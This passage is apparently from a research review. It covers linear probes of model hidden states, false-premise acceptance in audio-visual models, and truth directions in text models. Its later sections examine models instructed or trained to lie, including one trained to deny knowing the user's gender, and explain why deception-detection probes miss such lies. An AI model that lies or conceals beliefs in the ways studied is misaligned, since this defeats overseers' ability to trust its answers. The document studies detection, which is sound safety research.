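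Prompting Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step raised its acceptance of presupposed sounds to 82.9%. Training it on pairs of better and worse responses lowered its acceptance to 39.0%.

On IMAVB, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted nearly every premise when Nguyen and colleagues asked it directly whether the premise was true. IMAVB's audio premises are more abstract than the presence of a sound, so these failures may involve missing evidence more often.

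### Facts that never become a solution

Some tasks need more than one comparison. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed image models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. In the hardest version, the model had to choose three of eight items so that together they stayed within two budgets, were all compatible and met the rules on colour and type. Only one of the 56 possible combinations was valid.

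Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered every question about individual cards correctly on 362 of 400 grids when shown the whole grid. It chose the valid combination on only 5.8% of those 362, compared with 1.8% for random guessing. The larger Gemma-3 27B read every fact correctly from single cards but solved only 19.75% of the grids. It solved 33.5% when given the facts as text, so most of its failures don't depend on vision.

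Dai and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the last token before the answer, in four models. One predicted whether an item belonged to the valid combination, with an AUC of 0.685 to 0.729 on the eight-item grids. The other predicted whether the model's answer would be valid, with an AUC of only 0.521 to 0.611.

The researchers explicitly decline to interpret the first result as a hidden solution. A cheap, light item in the required colour is probably more likely to belong to the solution than an expensive, heavy one, so a probe could beat chance using facts about single cards, even if the model had not combined them. A probe that judged each of eight items correctly 70% of the time, independently, would also get all eight right only 5.8% of the time.

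The second result is weak evidence that the solution is missing, because each model gave only 23 to 50 valid answers on the 400 grids, leaving the probe few successes to learn from. The behavioural tests are more convincing. The same four models succeeded on 90% to 96% of the eight-item grids when only the colour and type rules applied, but on only 6% to 14% when all the rules did. Removing rules makes more combinations valid, which explains part of the difference, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B also found the right items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them. The models could locate the facts but most likely never worked out which combination satisfied all the rules.

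In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made one wrong item look attractive and kept the cases where this caused a previously correct model to fail. They then copied the hidden states from the original prompt into the run on the altered prompt. On four-item grids, this restored 96% of the answers of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a 36-layer model, when done at the first layer, 88% at layer 24 and 3% at layer 27. Copying the entire prompt at the first layer is almost the same as asking the original question, so the 96% doesn't show that the model had a hidden solution. The later drop suggests that by layer 27 the information used for the answer has already passed from the altered prompt to the answer tokens.

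### Probe results with more than one explanation

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared models' answers with probes of their hidden states on four kinds of yes-or-no question about simple images and documents. They trained the probes on about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B before and after they trained all the layers of its language model on the same tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

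| Task | Answers, before (%) | Probe, before (%) | Answers, after (%) | Probe, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Reading a word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
| Parts of a page | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.2 |

After training, answers about the parts of a page improved by 17 points while the probe's accuracy stayed the same, so training may have taught the model to use information it already encoded. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" could also explain part of the original gap. The researchers compared the probes with written answers, not with the logits behind them.

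The choice of examples is also a problem, because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only items that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered incorrectly. If that model had answered the same yes-or-no questions, the correct label would always be the opposite of its answer. A probe could then score well by learning to reverse mistakes that the smaller and larger models share, and the larger model could learn to do the same during training. In the word task, the false versions came from the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", and a classifier could identify many of these as misspellings without the image. The gaps in accuracy are real, but they don't show how much the original model had detected in the image.

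Conflicts can also arise while a model writes out its reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,522 long answers from three image models. The inputs contained contradictions between image and text, image and common knowledge, or text and common knowledge. GPT-5 split each answer into short claims and labelled each one as supported or as one of the three conflicts. Linear probes on the models' hidden states for these claims reached AUCs of 0.932 to 0.988.

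The three kinds of conflict come from different question collections with different prompts, so a probe that identifies the kind of conflict may only be detecting the prompt. For example, the prompts for conflicts between text and common knowledge include a list of wrong answers. Separating supported claims from all the others is a better test, and probes reach AUCs of 0.932 to 0.950 on it, but the proportion of conflicting text also varies between the collections.

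More importantly, the labels describe errors in the model's own text. A probe that can identify a false claim as the model writes it doesn't show that the model had detected the contradiction and kept it out of its answer.

Tang and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the five most likely next tokens, favouring those with less predicted conflict. As judged by a separate language model, this reduced obvious errors by about 30%. Like the logit adjustment in IMAVB, this result shows that an outside program can use the signal. Directly shifting the hidden states lowered the rate of conflict on some question sets and raised it on others.

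*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a model's internal processing of sound. It examines Qwen3-Omni, which is also one of the IMAVB models. The researchers gave the model 140 sound clips with four-option questions and applied the logit lens to the audio tokens. For each clip, they checked which option's first token ranked highest at any audio position in the middle layers. That option was correct 40.0% of the time with the real clip, 32.2% with a different clip of the same category and 21.8% with silence. These figures weight each answer position equally, so guessing scores 25%.

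Comparing the real clip with silence exaggerates the lens results. In the early layers, the score was 41.0% with the real clip and 38.0% with silence, so a score near 40% can arise without any sound. Comparing the real clip with a different clip is fairer because the two have similar numbers of audio positions. In that comparison, the real clip scored 7.8 points higher in the middle layers and 22.6 points higher in the late layers. The hidden states contain information about the sound, but this comparison doesn't show that it is concentrated in the middle layers.

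Fan and colleagues then took ten clips whose questions the model answered correctly with sound and incorrectly without it. They copied the audio tokens' states from the run with sound into the run without it. This restored all ten correct answers when done in the early layers, nine in the middle layers and none in the late layers. The model therefore uses the sound, and information leaves the audio tokens before the last fifth of the network. None of the questions contained a false claim about a sound, so the experiment can't show why Qwen3-Omni misses most of IMAVB's false audio premises.

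## How the mismatch signal compares with truth probes in text models

The IMAVB probes sort questions by whether a premise is true of a film clip, while truth probes in text models sort statements by whether they are true of the world. A truth direction is a direction in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate. If the mismatch signal lies along such a direction, audio-visual models apply a general representation of truth to video and audio. If it doesn't, findings about truth in text models do little to explain why OLA accepts the false premise about the blue polo shirt.

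### Three early methods

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to label statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. They made most of the false statements by inserting a random wrong value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The statements covered six topics, and the network was always tested on a topic left out of its training data. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got almost the same result. At layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 82.8%, ranging from 70% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Asking the model whether each statement was true gave an accuracy of only 56%.

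Burns and colleagues found a way to train a probe without labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The probe gives a probability of truth p₊ to the statement and p₋ to the negation, and training minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

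The weakness of this method is that the two members of such a pair differ in more than truth. IMAVB's questions also come in pairs, such as "maroon polo shirt" and "blue polo shirt", where exactly one fits the clip. But a probe that detected the word "blue" could satisfy the same formula without any information about the clip.

Marks and Tegmark used labels again, but with a simpler probe, a difference of means. The resulting directions worked across topics and sentence structures.

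### Computing a difference of means

The direction and the score of a new hidden state h are

d = (mean of h for true statements) − (mean of h for false statements)

score(h) = d·h / |d|,

where |d| is the length of d. The toy example from the introduction to probes had misleading questions at (3, 1) and (6, 4) and standard ones at (1, 3) and (4, 6). The means are (4.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 4.5), so the direction from standard to misleading is (2, −2). This is the same direction as the probe weights (1, −1), and it separates the questions perfectly. The method needs no optimisation, but it still picks up every average difference between the two groups, including differences in wording.

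The comparison group therefore determines what the direction represents. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in three small models in *Correctness Is a Direction*, an earlier version of their paper on hidden states and output scores. The first direction ran from questions with no answer to questions with the correct answer. It was very consistent across questions but picked the right answer only 26% to 35% of the time, because it mostly encoded whether an answer was present. The second ran from wrong answers to correct ones. It was less consistent but picked the right answer 45% to 67% of the time.

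### How far truth directions transfer

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated statements. Orgad and colleagues found that probes for errors transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that needed different skills. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure on negation to weak models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, so success on all six topics doesn't mean that the probes were accurate.

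Probe results also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, where the change is still under way, so part of the effect they attribute to capability may come from the choice of layer.

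The table gives more transfer results. The Llama-3.1-8B rows come from the same 2026 study of limits. The Llama-3.3-70B rows come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which used definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements.

| Model | Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One-step arithmetic | Simple factual statements | 0.96 |
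| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Five types of truth | Answers changed to agree with the user | About 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Statements under an instruction to be dishonest | Five types of truth | About 0.28 |

A probe can fail to transfer because the model hasn't computed whether the statement is true. This is probably much of the reason probes do poorly on three-step arithmetic, even when trained on that task. It doesn't fully explain the counting result. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained information that the two-city probe didn't detect.

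The prompt can also change the truth direction. When the researchers placed "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original. Unrelated text in the same positions also moved it, though less. IMAVB's prompts differ from plain statements much more than these prompts do, so poor transfer to them could come from the format alone.

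Ying and colleagues explain the mixed results by proposing a spectrum of directions, from those that separate true from false in many domains to those that do so in only one. Their main evidence is that a probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as a probe trained on that domain alone. This doesn't establish a shared representation, because the joint probe could be combining separate features. Suppose a hidden state has one number for the truth of text statements and another for the truth of claims about film, and each is zero when the other applies. A probe that adds the two numbers would succeed in both domains. A better test would leave one domain out of the joint training and test the probe on it.

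Comparing directions by angle is also risky. Armstrong and colleagues found that directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in two small models, and concluded that the models keep these kinds of correctness separate. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine, which measures the angle between two directions, explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. They replaced it with

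(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test states. This explained 98%. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it's hardly surprising that it predicts how well one probe does the other's job. But it's a better measure than the angle for comparing an IMAVB probe with a truth probe, because directions in which the states hardly vary count for little.

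### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to three assumptions behind most truth probes: that true and false are opposite ends of one axis, that a researcher's labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token holds the signal. They also tested probes on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Across 16 models, ordinary two-class probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence.

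Their own probe uses every token and has three classes. It transferred better to new topics, and its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. The extra class could make these directions far from opposite even if truth had a single axis. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and invented ones at (0, 3) because their names look unfamiliar. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for the false statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are perpendicular, although true and false statements are opposites on the first axis.

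The objection to forcing every statement into two classes is still valid and applies to IMAVB. A model that receives one frame every 2.8 seconds may miss the detail that makes a premise false. The premise is then labeled "misleading" even though the model's input neither supports nor contradicts it. A probe with a third class, trained on premises about moments cut from the clip, could distinguish missing evidence from a detected contradiction.

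Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted hidden states along their "true" direction, for example just before the model named the country in "The city of Riga is in". The shift changed the probability of the correct word relative to a random one, with an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a simple difference of means. Ying and colleagues found that shifts along domain-specific directions made correct answers more likely, whereas shifts along their most general direction slightly lowered performance. The model therefore may not use a direction even if it can be used to detect truth in many domains.

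### Recall of knowledge or truth

A model may give a false answer because it has learned nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a misleading association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, published at ACL 2026, argue that hidden states distinguish correct answers from the first kind of error but not the second. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama has strong links to Chicago. The same association would help it answer a question about where he worked. On this view, a probe detects whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject rather than whether the answer is true.

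The researchers gave two models 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if blocking this attention changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

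| Signal in Llama-3-8B | Associated errors (AUC) | Unassociated errors (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without using hidden states. Much of the probes' apparent success therefore comes from recognising obscure subjects, the problem that probe floors are meant to reveal.

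The results for associated errors are harder to interpret because the researchers selected these errors for being internally similar to correct answers. They acknowledge this for the attention results and point out that changing the hidden states of the subject and the last token had similar effects in both groups. But an AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the last token contains some information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers. The evidence supports "mainly recall" for this task, but it doesn't show that there is no truth signal.

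Negated statements count against the stronger reading. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but Paris and Australia are only weakly associated, so a probe that measured association would classify the statement as false. Probes trained on affirmative statements make this error in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but rank such statements correctly from the middle layers on. The models must therefore combine the association with the word "not". But this evidence concerns statements in the prompt, while Cheang and colleagues studied answers that the model produced.

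Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge test also suggests that probes detect more than whether the model recalls the subject. Their probe ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58. Both answers concern the same subject, so the model's familiarity with it can't explain the ranking.

### Tests on text that models wrote

Random false statements, such as that hydrogen's atomic number is 34, may be easier to detect than the errors models make. Servedio and colleagues first tested this by replacing the random errors with ones plausible to each model. Average accuracy in Llama 2 at layer 16 fell from 82.8% to 74.5%, or to 76.9% when the classifier also trained on the new statements. The implausibility of the random errors thus explained part of the original result, but far from all of it.

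They then had the models answer trivia questions ten times each and kept questions with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Classifiers trained and tested on this text averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy across the layers of Llama 2, and 56% to 58% in OPT-6.7B. Choosing a better threshold made little difference.

This selection makes the test unusually hard. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may be unsure of the answer, in which case its hidden states contain little for a probe to detect. The selection also removes the easily detected errors on obscure subjects that helped the probes in Cheang and colleagues' study. Accuracy near 57% is therefore good evidence that earlier tests overstated how well probes detect difficult errors, but it doesn't show how well probes work on ordinary questions.

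Bao and colleagues obtained a more favourable result without this selection. They trained a probe on simple factual statements and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's own trivia answers, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The probe transferred from statements to answers, but it accepted many wrong answers, and some of its success could again come from recognising questions about unfamiliar subjects.

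A film clip supplies the relevant facts along with the question. A model can't work out from recalled knowledge that the younger man's shirt is maroon, but it can use that knowledge to judge a premise implausible, like the one about electronic music and a 1950s jazz club. The recall argument therefore applies to any part of the IMAVB signal that would remain if the model were given the question without the film.

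Some text studies also supply the facts in the prompt. Bao and colleagues applied probes trained on plain statements to questions about a passage and to summaries of an article, and report that the probes did better than chance in most cases. These tasks are the closest text equivalent of checking a premise against a clip. But the question sets, SciQ and BoolQ, mostly concern real facts, so a model may know an answer without the passage. Passages that contradict common knowledge would test more directly whether a model uses the context, as pictures of blue bananas do for image models.

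### Truthful heads inherited from a text model

Qwen2.5-Omni was built from a text model, so it may have kept that model's mechanisms for checking claims. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, looked for such inherited mechanisms in attention heads. They gave models a text or an image as context, along with a question and an answer that either did or didn't agree with the context. For each head, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of the answer. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits.

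They then compared the scores of corresponding heads in related models. In two model families that included Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, correlations between text models and their multimodal descendants ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. In some of these comparisons, the multimodal model received only text, or text with a black image, so not all of these correlations involve vision. Correlations between the text model Vicuna and its image-reading descendants were still 0.51 to 0.64 when the models used different datasets and kinds of input. Vicuna's correlation with Mistral, an unrelated model, was at most 0.08.

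The likely reason is that further training barely changed the heads. The average difference in attention weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and the models built from it, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The low correlation with Mistral is less informative than it looks, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in the other.

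The study shows that each head's usefulness to a probe transfers from the text model to its descendant. This makes a shared truth direction more plausible but does not demonstrate one, because probe accuracy would be the same if "true" pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

Choi and colleagues also used the scores to change the models' behaviour. They multiplied each head's output by

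g = 1 + λ · norm(S),

where S is the Truth Score, norm rescales it relative to the other heads in its layer, and λ sets the strength. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, Qwen2.5-Omni's gates ran from 1 for the lowest-scoring head in a layer to 1.3 for the highest. The researchers tried scores from the text model and scores from Qwen2.5-Omni itself.

| Test of Qwen2.5-Omni | No gates (%) | Scores from text model (%) | Own scores (%) |
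|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, COCO images | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| POPE accuracy, A-OKVQA images | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| Invented objects among those in captions | 5.26 | 5.94 | 5.54 |
| Captions with an invented object | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

Accuracy on object questions improved by about 1 to 2 points, and the text model's scores worked as well as the model's own. Captions didn't clearly improve. The share of invented objects rose, although about three fewer captions out of 500 contained one. Other models gained more on captions, but LLaVA-1.5 gained nothing on the object questions.

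As a control, the researchers applied random gates to two other models, which lowered their accuracy. But the random gates ranged from 0 to 2, much more widely than the original gates, so they would probably do more damage regardless of which heads they favoured. Shuffling the original gates among the heads would be a fairer comparison. All of these tests used still images without sound, so they can't show that inherited heads help Qwen2.5-Omni check a premise against a soundtrack.

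### A transfer test between text and film

The existing evidence doesn't justify calling the mismatch signal a truth direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested their probes on IMAVB questions, and the wording of those questions could explain much of the score. Even in text models, truth directions often fail on a new task. Training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on IMAVB would address both problems, because it would test transfer to a new task with a probe that hadn't learned to rely on IMAVB wording such as "blue".

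Qwen2.5-Omni would be a good model to start with. Researchers would give it true and false statements, including negated ones, without any film and compute a difference-of-means direction at each layer. They would then score the hidden states for IMAVB's questions along these directions, keeping visual and audio questions separate. If the model represents false premises the same way it represents false statements, misleading questions should score closer to the false end. The reverse test would apply directions computed from IMAVB to the text statements.

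A poor result from this simple version could come from the change of prompt, so the test needs steps in between.

| Test item | Source of the relevant fact | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Training data | "The city of Paris is in Australia." |
| Question with a false premise | Training data | Which river runs through Paris, the Australian city? |
| Question about a written scene | Text in the prompt | The text mentions a maroon shirt, the question a blue one |
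| Question about a clip | Film in the prompt | The film shows a maroon shirt, the question mentions a blue one |

The last three rows would use the same six answer options. If transfer failed between the first and second rows, the direction would depend on whether a claim is a statement or part of a question. If it failed between the second and third, that would suggest the model treats remembered facts and supplied facts differently. If the direction worked for the written scene but not for the clip, the cause would be the change from text to film, which could involve poor perception, a separate representation, or both.

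If a truth direction learned from text also worked on visual questions, the test would need to be repeated without the film, as it was for the original probes, because the direction could be responding to implausible descriptions. An AUC of 0.70 with the film and 0.52 without it would be strong evidence that the model applies a general representation of truth to the picture.

With 500 misleading and 500 standard visual questions, chance alone can move the AUC by about 0.04 in either direction. Picking the best of many layers would add to this, so the researchers should choose the layer using separate clips. An AUC far below 0.5 would mean that the direction separates the questions but with true and false reversed, as in the early layers with negated statements.

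If transfer failed in both directions, joint training could still reveal a shared representation that the separate probes had missed. A single probe would be trained on text statements and false visual premises, then tested on false audio premises. The result would be evidence of a shared representation only if this probe outperformed both a probe trained on the visual premises alone and a classifier given only the questions.

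## What the gap means for honesty and for catching errors

The term "representation-action gap" can suggest that a model knows its answer is wrong. The gap shows dishonesty only if four things are true: the model represents the mismatch, the representation amounts to a belief, the answer asserts the opposite of that belief, and the model gives the answer in order to mislead.

For false visual details, the IMAVB probes partly support the first premise, because most of them slightly outperform a classifier that reads only the question. For false audio details, most of them do worse than that classifier, so they give the premise little support.

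### When a representation counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that "the shirt is maroon" and "the shirt is not maroon" don't both count as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

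The IMAVB signal is moderately accurate for vision. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether it is coherent or whether one probe works on other kinds of claims. They also did not shift the models' hidden states to see whether the models use the signal.

A signal counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it, so the less the signal affects the model's answers, the weaker the case for calling it a belief. This is a difficulty for the whole argument, which needs a signal that affects some of the model's outputs but not the answer in question.

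Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built text models with this property in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained one model to treat the user as a woman but to deny, when asked directly, having any information about the user's gender. For example, the model uses the feminine form of the verb when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French for the user. On new questions where gender mattered indirectly, the better of two such base models behaved as intended in 78% of cases.

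A similar test for IMAVB would be to ask OLA to describe the younger man's clothes. If OLA wrote "maroon" and then accepted the question about a blue polo shirt, the colour would affect one output but not the other. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in text models, similarly checks whether a model answers related questions consistently before treating those answers as its belief. IMAVB's multiple-choice questions are about the woman's dress, not the shirt, so they provide no such evidence about the changed detail.

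### Assertion and intent

The answer "D" to the polo shirt question means that the dress is red, which is true. In conversation, answering without comment can suggest that the speaker accepts the rest of the question. A letter on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of that, because a test-taker may pick the option that the question writer seems to want.

Under the true-or-false prompt, by contrast, a model that answers "TRUE" to a false description does assert something false. Qwen2.5-Omni did so for nearly all the false visual premises, but its answer barely depended on the film. The probes also used hidden states from the six-option prompt, so the evidence of what the model represents and the evidence of what it asserts come from different prompts.

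No result in the IMAVB study supports the fourth premise. The researchers never tested whether an incentive to mislead made false acceptances more common.

A similar gap occurs in Whisper, a speech-to-text model that sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. In *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), linear probes on the hidden states of Whisper's text decoder separated speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28. The two kinds of recording mostly came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in recording quality. With that caveat, the result shows that a probe can find a distinction that the output doesn't reflect, even when the model has no plausible intent to mislead.

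The narrower charge of lying doesn't require the fourth premise, only that the model state something it believes is false. Cooney and colleagues add that the model must know the statement is false in the context where it makes it. The IMAVB results don't establish lying under that definition either, because it is still unclear whether the models believe their answers are false and whether those answers count as assertions.

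### Three ways for a probe and an answer to disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether disagreement between a model's answers and linear probes of its last layer implies deception. It tested two older text models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and distinguished three patterns.

In the first case, called confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In the polo shirt example, OLA might put 95% of its probability on "red" while the probe gives a 55% chance that the question is misleading. "Deception" (the quotation marks are in the original) means that the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, as it would be if it gave a 97% chance in the same example. Heterogeneity means that, across a set of questions, the probe does better on some and the model's answers do better on others.

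Liu and colleagues state that what they call "deception" must occur whenever a model believes one thing and chooses to say another, but can also occur when it does not. Even by this loose standard, deception was rare on two of their three question sets.

| Question set | GPT-J's answers (%) | Probe (%) | Combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
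| SciQ, science questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The combination is a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities. On SciQ it clearly beats the probe, so the model's answers contain information that the probe lacks. CREAK was the only dataset with many cases of "deception", and the probes also made many errors there. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guessing. A model that called nearly every claim true would get that score, and every false claim that the probe confidently identified would then count as "deception". Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results.

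The probe's advantage also comes partly from training. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, the model beat the probe of the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

Nguyen and colleagues could sort IMAVB's questions in the same way, because they have both the probes' probabilities and the models' logits. The apparent cases of "deception" would be the misleading questions where the probe's probability of "misleading" is at least 90% and the model's combined probability for E and F is below 10%. To interpret that count, they would also need to count the standard questions that meet the same probe threshold. If the two counts were similar, most of the apparent cases could be probe errors.

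### Deference or a habit of answering

Nguyen and colleagues connect IMAVB to research on sycophancy, the tendency to defer to what the user says or seems to want, because the false detail comes from the user's question. But a model might also accept the detail simply because it tends to answer the question it was asked, whoever wrote it. Three prompts about the same clip would help distinguish these explanations from poor vision.

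| Prompt | Poor vision | Sycophancy | Habit of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the younger man's polo shirt? | Often wrong | Maroon | Maroon |
| I think his polo shirt is blue. What colour is it? | Often wrong | Blue | Maroon |
| What colour is the woman's dress when the man faces the younger man in the blue polo shirt? | Red | Red | Red |

IMAVB's basic test uses only the last kind of prompt, for which all three explanations predict the same answer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* by Alpman and Altun (2026) uses a comparison closer to the first two rows. It counts a text model's answer as sycophantic if the model changed it to match a bias in the user's prompt.

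The available evidence fits a habit of answering somewhat better than it fits deference to the user. In the study of audio hallucination attacks, Gemini 3 Pro accepted absent sounds far more often when the question presupposed them than when the user asked directly whether they were audible. The user mentioned the sound in both cases, so deference to the mention alone can't explain the difference. On IMAVB, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected most of the true visual premises once the true-or-false prompt also asked for an explanation, which a model with a stable tendency to agree with users should not do.

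The distinction may matter little to the user, since the model fails to correct the mistake about the shirt either way. But it matters for fixing the problem, because training a model to resist a user's opinions might not help one that never checks background details.

### Probes for deliberate deception in text models

In some studies of text models, the experimenters do give the model an instruction or a reason to lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on simple facts paired with prompts that called for honesty or deception. They reported that a probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold on single tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe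 caught 73.2%.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers models told to lie and models trained to lie. Probes like Apollo's performed close to chance in many of the collection's settings, as did a method that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classifies the pattern of answers.

Cooney and colleagues suspected that some of the models in such tests weren't lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say so by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief, including the one that denies knowing the user's gender. The next table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

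| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe's accuracy was only 0.52 because its threshold, set on ordinary chat responses, did not suit the new cases. It still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75. A language model given the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models that write the belief in their reasoning.

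Larger models may be easier to probe. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They also removed predictive directions one after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that carried the signal. If the mismatch signal in OLA is spread out similarly, deleting a single direction would leave most of it in place.

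The labels remain a serious problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues checked one part of Liars' Bench with another language model, whose judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of the labels on supposedly honest answers. IMAVB's labels are much more reliable, but they don't describe what the model believes or intends.

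A probe should also work better than simply asking the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detectors on models that give untruthful answers on censored subjects. Asking a model to classify its own response was a strong method, though probes were faster and needed less compute. The nearest equivalent in IMAVB is the true-or-false prompt, which worked badly for most models. Probes may therefore be more useful there, provided that they rely on the film rather than the wording.

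None of these deception studies uses video with sound, so there is no direct evidence on whether such probes work in audio-visual models.

### An honesty test with images

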